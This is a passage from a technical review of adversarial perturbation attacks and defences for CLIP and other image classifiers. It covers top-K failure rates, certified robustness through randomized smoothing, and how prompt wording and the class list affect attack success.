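| 2 | 47.1 | 10.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 12.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 6.2 | 43.7 | 50 |

After the attack, the original class usually ranked second on the digits, but its rank was close to random on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were large, with a maximum pixel change about nine times that of kFool, so they may have obscured much of the image.

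kFool pushed the original class out of the top five for more than 99% of images on both datasets when its own setting was k = 5. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and k = 5, its perturbations were about 2.5 times as long as those of DeepFool, which stops at the first boundary. Even so, the largest change to any pixel value was under one colour step in 255 on average.

This ratio may exaggerate how much harder it is to push a class out of the top five. A slower top-K version of C&W succeeded on 99.9% of ImageNet images with perturbations about half as long as those of Euclidean kFool. kFool needed larger perturbations against adversarially trained networks, so training against top-1 attacks also gave some protection against top-five attacks.

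Tursynbek and colleagues also computed universal perturbations with a budget of 10/255 and tested them on 40,000 ImageNet images. On ResNet-18, a standard universal perturbation, designed only to change the top prediction, changed it for 77.3% of images. It pushed the original class out of the top three for 66.0% of all images, or about 85% of those it fooled. A perturbation built with kFool did this for only slightly more images, 67.2%. A single perturbation has to work on many images, so it probably moves some of them well past the first decision boundary. Image-specific attacks on CLIP may therefore produce different ranks from universal ones.

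### How success falls as K grows

Reza and colleagues compared values of K more directly using GSBAK, their query-based attack. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images it classified correctly, and repeated the attack with a separate objective for each K. The table gives success rates in percent for two limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Untargeted attacks had 30,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 40,000.

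| K | Untargeted, length 1 | Untargeted, length 2 | Targeted, length 2 | Targeted, length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 99.3 | 69.9 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 46.8 | 92.0 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 93.9 | 33.8 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 92.6 | 22.0 | 63.4 |

A perturbation of length 1 spread equally over all 150,528 pixel values changes each by about 0.66 colour steps. At this length, pushing the true class out of the top four was much harder than pushing it out of first place. At length 2, the difference was only 6.7 points. Results for larger K are therefore most informative at lengths too short for top-1 attacks to succeed on nearly every image.

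Part of the decline comes from the attack rather than the classifier. Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, to the same goal. Its success rate at length 1 fell from 76.1% at K = 1 to 30.0% at K = 4, a much steeper decline than GSBAK's. With only 1,000 queries, GSBAK's success rate fell from 29.2% to 3.6% over the same range of K.

An ideal attack on CLIP could not succeed more often at a larger K either, because a class that leaves the top four has also lost first place. The success rate may fall by a quite different amount as K grows, since the decline depends on the margins and on the angles between CLIP's class text vectors.

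### Restoring the original class

A defence can also provide indirect evidence about the true class's rank. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack an adversarial image a second time, lowering the score of the currently predicted class until the prediction changes. The second attack has no access to the true class, so it succeeds only if the true class is the next to become the top prediction.

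They tested this on targeted attacks against a VGG-19, a convolutional network for ImageNet. Each attack targeted the class ranked second, third, fourth or fifth on the clean image. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that regained their original class when the second attack used the fast gradient sign method. The last column gives the average length of the initial perturbation for targets ranked second and fifth.

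| Initial attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.7 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 2.35 → 23.60 |
| BIM | 99.7 | 95.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| C&W | 97.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 0.16 → 0.20 |

Images were harder to restore when the target class had ranked lower on the clean image. Ganeshan and colleagues defined this clean-image rank as the "New Label Old Rank", and it does not measure how far the true class fell. After a C&W attack towards the fifth class, the true class was still the next to take the lead for 83.3% of images. It may well have ranked second for most of them.

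Perturbation length grew with the target's rank, which complicates the comparison. With the fast gradient sign method, the perturbation became ten times as long and most restorations failed, whereas with C&W it became only about a quarter longer and most succeeded. Perturbation length may therefore matter more than the target's original rank.

For CLIP, this suggests that a second attack would work best after attacks that stop near the first boundary. PGD with cross-entropy does not stop there, so another class is more likely to become the top prediction when the second attack begins.

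### Certified top-K accuracy

The accuracies above were measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a given length can push a class out of the top K. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives such a guarantee.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and labels them with an ordinary classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the K most frequent labels. The noise limits how much a small perturbation of the image can change these frequencies. If the true class has frequency p, a perturbation of length R can lower it to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The same perturbation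 can raise the total frequency of a group of classes from q to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ).

To push the true class out of the top K, K competitors must each become at least as frequent as it is. Any t of these competitors must then have a total frequency of at least t times that of the true class. Take the K most frequent competitors on the clean image, and let q_t be the total frequency of the t least frequent among them. The true class is safe if, for at least one t between 1 and K,

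Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ) / t.

The certified radius is the length R at which this stops being true for every t. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible without further assumptions about the classifier.

As an invented example, suppose σ = 0.5, the true class has frequency 0.5, and its three strongest competitors have frequencies 0.2, 0.1 and 0.08. The certified radius is 0.21 for first place and 0.38 for the top three. The top-three radius is almost twice as large because an attacker has to raise three competitors above the true class at once.

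With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and σ = 0.5, the certified accuracy for perturbations shorter than 0.5 was 46.6% for the top one, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. For about 16% of the images, the true class was guaranteed to be in the top five but not to be first. The frequencies are estimates from a limited number of noisy copies, so each guarantee has a small, controlled probability of being wrong.

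These guarantees cover only very small perturbations. Changing all 150,528 pixel values by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52, about three times the limit of 0.5. Even the smallest budget in most attacks on CLIP therefore allows perturbations outside the certified range.

The theorem applies to any classifier, including zero-shot CLIP with a fixed list of classes, but the radius is useful only if the model still classifies the noisy copies correctly. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to about 127 colour steps. In the drift experiments of Malik and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of only about 28 steps lowered the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 by roughly ten points. Less noise would preserve more accuracy but shorten the radius, which is proportional to σ when the frequencies stay the same.

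### What a measurement should report

To measure top-K failure in CLIP, researchers should record the rank of the true class for every image, both before and after the attack. This requires little extra computation, because CLIP has to compute the image's similarity to every class anyway. A useful report would include:

- **The rank distribution.** The share of images whose true class ranks below K, for many values of K, distinguishes a swap at the top of the list from a fall to the bottom.
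- **The number of classes.** Readers need it to work out the random level, K/C.
- **Clean top-K accuracy.** ViT-B/32 leaves the true ImageNet class out of the top five for 16.4% of clean images, so an attack isn't responsible for those failures.
- **The attack.** Its objective, budget, number of steps and stopping rule all affect the final rank. The report should also say whether the attacker perturbs images that CLIP already misclassifies.

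Cross-entropy attacks can miss some top-K failures, so for each K, researchers should also run an attack that aims to push the true class out of the top K. They should count an image as a failure at that K if either attack does so.

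## How prompt wording and the class list affect an attack

The rank of the true class depends on both the image and the texts that represent the classes. An attack that weakens an image's match with "a photo of a dog" might leave its match with "a furry animal that barks" intact, so the image would still match the concept of a dog. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, researchers can test this by comparing the attacked image's embedding with other texts.

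Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) left CLIP's weights unchanged and found, in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, that the success of both attacks and defences depends on the prompt. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) studies whether one attacked image can mislead a vision-language model under many different prompts. This is harder to analyse for models that process the image and the prompt together, because a new prompt can change how the model uses the image.

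### Similarity to richer descriptions

In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked images from six ImageNet animal classes, using PGD to lower each image's similarity to a single template sentence naming its true class. They then compared the clean and attacked images under three measures of similarity.

| Measure | What it compares | Attacked images that became less similar to their true class |
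|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | the image with one template sentence | 100% |
| CuPL | the image with descriptions written by a language model | 64.8% |
| WCA | patches of the image with descriptions of the same kind | 28.6% |

The 100% only confirms that the attack worked, since the attack minimised this score. Under the other two measures, many images matched their true class better after the attack than before.

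An attack can lower an image's similarity to the template but raise its similarity to a description, because the two texts point in slightly different directions. Suppose the texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the attack lowers the image's similarity to the template by 0.06. This change alone lowers the similarity to the description by 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048. If the attack also moves the embedding by more than 0.08 along the part of the description's direction that is perpendicular to the template, the similarity to the description rises overall.

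The experiment measures similarity only to the true class, so it does not show that CLIP still recognises the animal. If similarity to the true class rises from 0.27 to 0.28 while similarity to a wrong class rises from 0.25 to 0.31, the image is misclassified even though it matches the true class better than before. An attack could easily have this effect by moving the embedding towards long descriptions in general. The percentages also count a tiny fall in similarity the same as a large one.

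The lowest figure, 28.6%, also reflects the effect of cropping, because WCA cuts the image into patches, which weakens an ordinary PGD perturbation regardless of the text. Only the drop from 100% to 64.8% comes from wording alone.

COLA, the defence that compares several cropped views of an image with 50 texts per class, is a better test because it ranks all the classes. It still misclassified most images from four variants of ImageNet under the C&W attack.

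### Training on several descriptions

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on one template are poor training material, and propose semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT):

1. A language model describes what each class looks like.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and SAFT keeps the five most similar. This is meant to remove false descriptions, such as a dog with wings.
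3. Two-step PGD at 1/255 lowers the image's average similarity to the five descriptions.
4. Training adjusts the image encoder to raise that average again.

An image's average similarity to five descriptions equals the dot product of the image embedding with the mean of the five text vectors. The attack therefore still pushes the image embedding away from a single direction, and it can succeed even if the image still matches one or two of the descriptions well.

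SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, an earlier fine-tuning method that uses the text to guide the encoder's attention. After training ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet with each method, the table shows average accuracy (%) on 15 other datasets.

| Test | TGA-ZSR | SAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| C&W, 1/255 | 29.9 | 37.5 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
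| PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | 7.1 | 8.7 |

The gain shrinks to 1.2 points under AutoAttack, the hardest test at 1/255. It also depends on the training data. After one epoch on ImageNet, SAFT's robust accuracy was 30.8%, below TeCoA's 31.3% and PMG-AFT's 32.8%, but its clean accuracy was at least 8 points higher.

The variety of descriptions probably does not cause the improvement. On Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, average robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description per class, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR, the method SAFT was meant to improve, averages 47.1% on the same datasets, so five of the ten settings tested did worse than it. Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions based on this comparison, so the main results may be slightly inflated.

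### Fort's attacks on related labels

The first experiments of this kind date from January 2021, about a week after OpenAI presented CLIP. Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* perturbed CIFAR-10 images to make CLIP assign them a chosen wrong label. Fewer than 100 gradient steps typically raised that label's probability above 90%.

Fort then replaced all ten labels with related ones and classified the same images again. An aeroplane attacked to match "frog" matched "toad". Another, attacked to match "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the clean image still matched "vehicle that flies in the air". The attacks transferred much less reliably to such vague descriptions than to synonyms. He concluded that an attack makes the image resemble the broad concept to CLIP and does not merely exploit one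 label. His examples show that attacks can transfer, but he published no success rates, so it is unclear how often they do.

The geometry predicts both the transfer and its limits. Suppose an attack moves the embedding by 0.08(t_v − t_y), towards the wrong class v and away from the true class y. Let t′_v and t′_y be the text vectors of the new labels. The wrong label's gain on the true one is then

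0.08 × (t_v − t_y)·(t′_v − t′_y).

The next table uses invented similarities and assumes that the true class leads by 0.02 on the clean image under every wording.

| New labels | Similarity to the old label of the same class | Similarity to the old label of the other class | Gain of the wrong class | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.048 | −0.028 |
| Synonyms | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
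| Vague descriptions | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.016 | +0.004 |

The attack transfers to the synonyms but not to the vague descriptions. Doubling its length would make it transfer to both. An attack that continues until CLIP assigns the wrong class a high probability, as Fort's did, should therefore be more likely to work after the prompts are reworded than one that stops at the first decision boundary.

Fort's results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Fort pushed the image embedding towards a particular wrong class and checked which of ten labels ranked first. Zhang and colleagues pushed it away from one sentence, without targeting a wrong class, and measured only its similarity to the true class.

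### A written label in the image

CLIP recognizes written words, so text in an image affects its embedding. In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. With the correct name on each image, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 87.37% to 100%. With a wrong name, CLIP usually predicted the written class.

Small pixel perturbations could change CLIP's prediction even when a class name was written on the image. In one example, CLIP classified a picture of a bird with the word "deer" on it as a deer, and an attack then made it choose "automobile" with 98% probability. Images with the correct name on them were also easy to attack. The written name made CLIP more confident in the right answer without making that answer noticeably harder to change. However, Fort didn't measure the smallest successful perturbation, so the name may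 have provided a little protection.

He also limited the attack to parts of the image. Changing only the pixels outside the sticker worked almost as well as changing all of them, with 96% for "automobile" in the same example. Changing only the sticker often failed with the same budget. Fort suggests this may be because the sticker is small. That fits the linear account, since fewer pixels give the attacker fewer small effects to add up. In one case, the attack on the sticker partly stopped CLIP from reading the word, and the probability of the true class, "bird", rose.

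With an attacked sticker pasted onto new images, CLIP chose the class of the object in the picture rather than the class favored by the written word or the perturbation. The perturbation had been fitted to one image, so it lost most of its effect on others, but it still weakened the effect of the written word.

### Similar classes and the size of the margin

The more similar two class texts are, the less either class can lead the other. This lead, or margin, cannot exceed the length of t_y − t_j, which is √(2 − 2s) if the texts have a cosine similarity of s. The limit falls from 0.775 at s = 0.7 to 0.447 at s = 0.9.

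*TIMA* tested a CLIP model fine-tuned with TeCoA and attacked at 8/255. For each image, it compared the highest-scoring wrong class's lead over the true class with the similarity between the two class texts. The correlation was −0.685, so the wrong class tended to lead by less when its text was more similar to the true class's. The paper concludes the opposite, that similar classes lose more margin. This may be because it defines the margin as the wrong class's score minus the true class's, which reverses the usual sign.

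The correlation describes how far ahead the wrong class ended up, not how much perturbation it needed to get there. A small lead therefore does not mean that the image was hard to attack. Similar classes gain on each other slowly, as the earlier near-synonym calculation showed, but they often start close together.

The same sign matters in TIMA's training method. According to the paper's text, the true class should lead similar classes by more, but the loss as printed does the reverse. It requires a lead of m(1 − s) over any class that scores nearly as high as the true class, or higher, on the clean image, and a lead of m over the others. With the default m = 0.1, the required lead is 0.01 over a confusable class with s = 0.9 and 0.03 over one with s = 0.7.

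TIMA also changes the text vectors, pushing them apart while keeping CLIP's predictions on clean images close to the original ones. LAAT, an earlier method, spreads the text vectors without constraining these predictions. Its clean accuracy averaged 47.8% over 14 datasets, compared with 59.3% for TIMA and 67.8% for the original CLIP. Moving class text vectors apart can therefore damage the relations between them that CLIP needs to classify clean images.

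At 8/255, TIMA averaged 21.7% robust accuracy and TeCoA 8.4%, but the true figures are probably lower. In the same tests, undefended CLIP classified 10.1% of attacked Food-101 images correctly at 8/255 but only 4.0% at 1/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the attack at 8/255 must have missed many that would have worked.

### Broad and specific classes

An attack can make CLIP confuse a horse with a zebra or with a car. If CLIP predicts "zebra", the image still matches the broader category "equine". Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested both specific classes and broad categories in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (CVPR 2026). They took ImageNet's broad categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and had ChatGPT-4o propose categories for the other datasets.

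The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with TeCoA. The attacks use AutoAttack at 1/255, and each is computed at one level and tested at both.

| Images | Specific class correct | Broad category correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Attacked at the specific level | 37.6 | 55.3 |
| Attacked at the broad level | 46.6 | 47.2 |

After an attack on the specific class, the model still predicted the right broad category but the wrong specific class for at least 17.7% of images. On clean images, accuracy on the broad category and accuracy on the specific class differed by only 9.2 points. This is the most direct evidence that a concept can partly survive an attack. Errors within the right category are what one would expect if the attack pushed embeddings across the nearest class boundary.

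Attacks on broad categories also lowered accuracy on specific classes by 6.0 points, 40% of the loss from attacking those classes directly. To stop matching "equine", an embedding has to move away from what the texts for "horse" and "zebra" have in common, so both classes tend to drop in the ranking. The transfer is incomplete because CLIP scores "equine" with its own text vector, not from the scores for "horse" and "zebra". An image can therefore match "horse" best among the specific classes and "car" best among the broad categories.

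Dong and colleagues use these attacks for training. Their method places the class tree in hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent trees with little distortion, and computes a single perturbation against all levels of the tree. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy on specific classes was 42.7%, compared with 37.6% for TeCoA. A version trained on attacks against only the specific classes reached 40.2%, so about half of the gain came from also attacking the broader categories.

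The transfer figures warrant caution because the new model was more accurate on specific classes for images attacked at the broad level (63.3%) than for clean images (62.1%). Label leakage could have caused this, or the two figures may come from different sets of images. The experiments also used fine-tuned encoders and a small perturbation budget. The broad category may remain correct less often when an attacker can move the original CLIP's embeddings much further.

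### Changing the class list after the attack

Once the attack is finished, the image embedding is fixed, and changing the list affects only the texts around it.

**Adding a class** moves the true class down one place if the new class scores higher. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) measured the effect on clean images. ViT-B/32 classified 81.2% of CIFAR-100's insects correctly when the list contained only insects, and accuracy fell as other groups of classes were added. Until someone measures how much further accuracy would fall on attacked images, it can only be estimated from the geometry of the embeddings.

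The level of detail in the class list could greatly affect top-K accuracy. In the invented example from the first section, "cat" ranks third for an attacked image of a cat, behind "dog" and "fox". If 20 dog breeds replace "dog" and all of them score higher than "cat", then "cat" drops to 22nd place and out of the top five, even though neither the image nor the attack has changed.

**Removing a class** from the list helps only if that class ranked above the true class. Restoring the correct prediction requires removing every class that ranks above the true one. There is only one such class if the attack stopped just past the first decision boundary, but there could be hundreds after a long cross-entropy attack on ImageNet.

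**Rewording a class** can move the true class up or down in the ranking. If two wordings have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their vectors are 0.2 apart, so the image's similarity to the class can change by as much as 0.2, ten times the clean margin of 0.02 in the earlier examples. The change is usually much smaller, because the image embedding rarely points along the difference between the two vectors.

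Changing the template for every class should affect an attack less than changing the description of one class. If the template added the same vector to every class's text embedding, it would shift all the scores equally, but rescaling the embeddings to length 1 makes this only approximately true. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 templates, including "a photo of my {label}" and "a tattoo of the {label}". Average robust accuracy on three datasets stayed between 50.0% and 53.4% for SAFT and between 43.6% and 46.8% for TGA-ZSR. If they recomputed the attack for each template, as is usual, these results show that no template was much safer than the others, but not how well an attack computed with one template works against another.

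Rewording the class list or keeping it secret is unlikely to protect CLIP from a label-free attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know the prompts or the classes.
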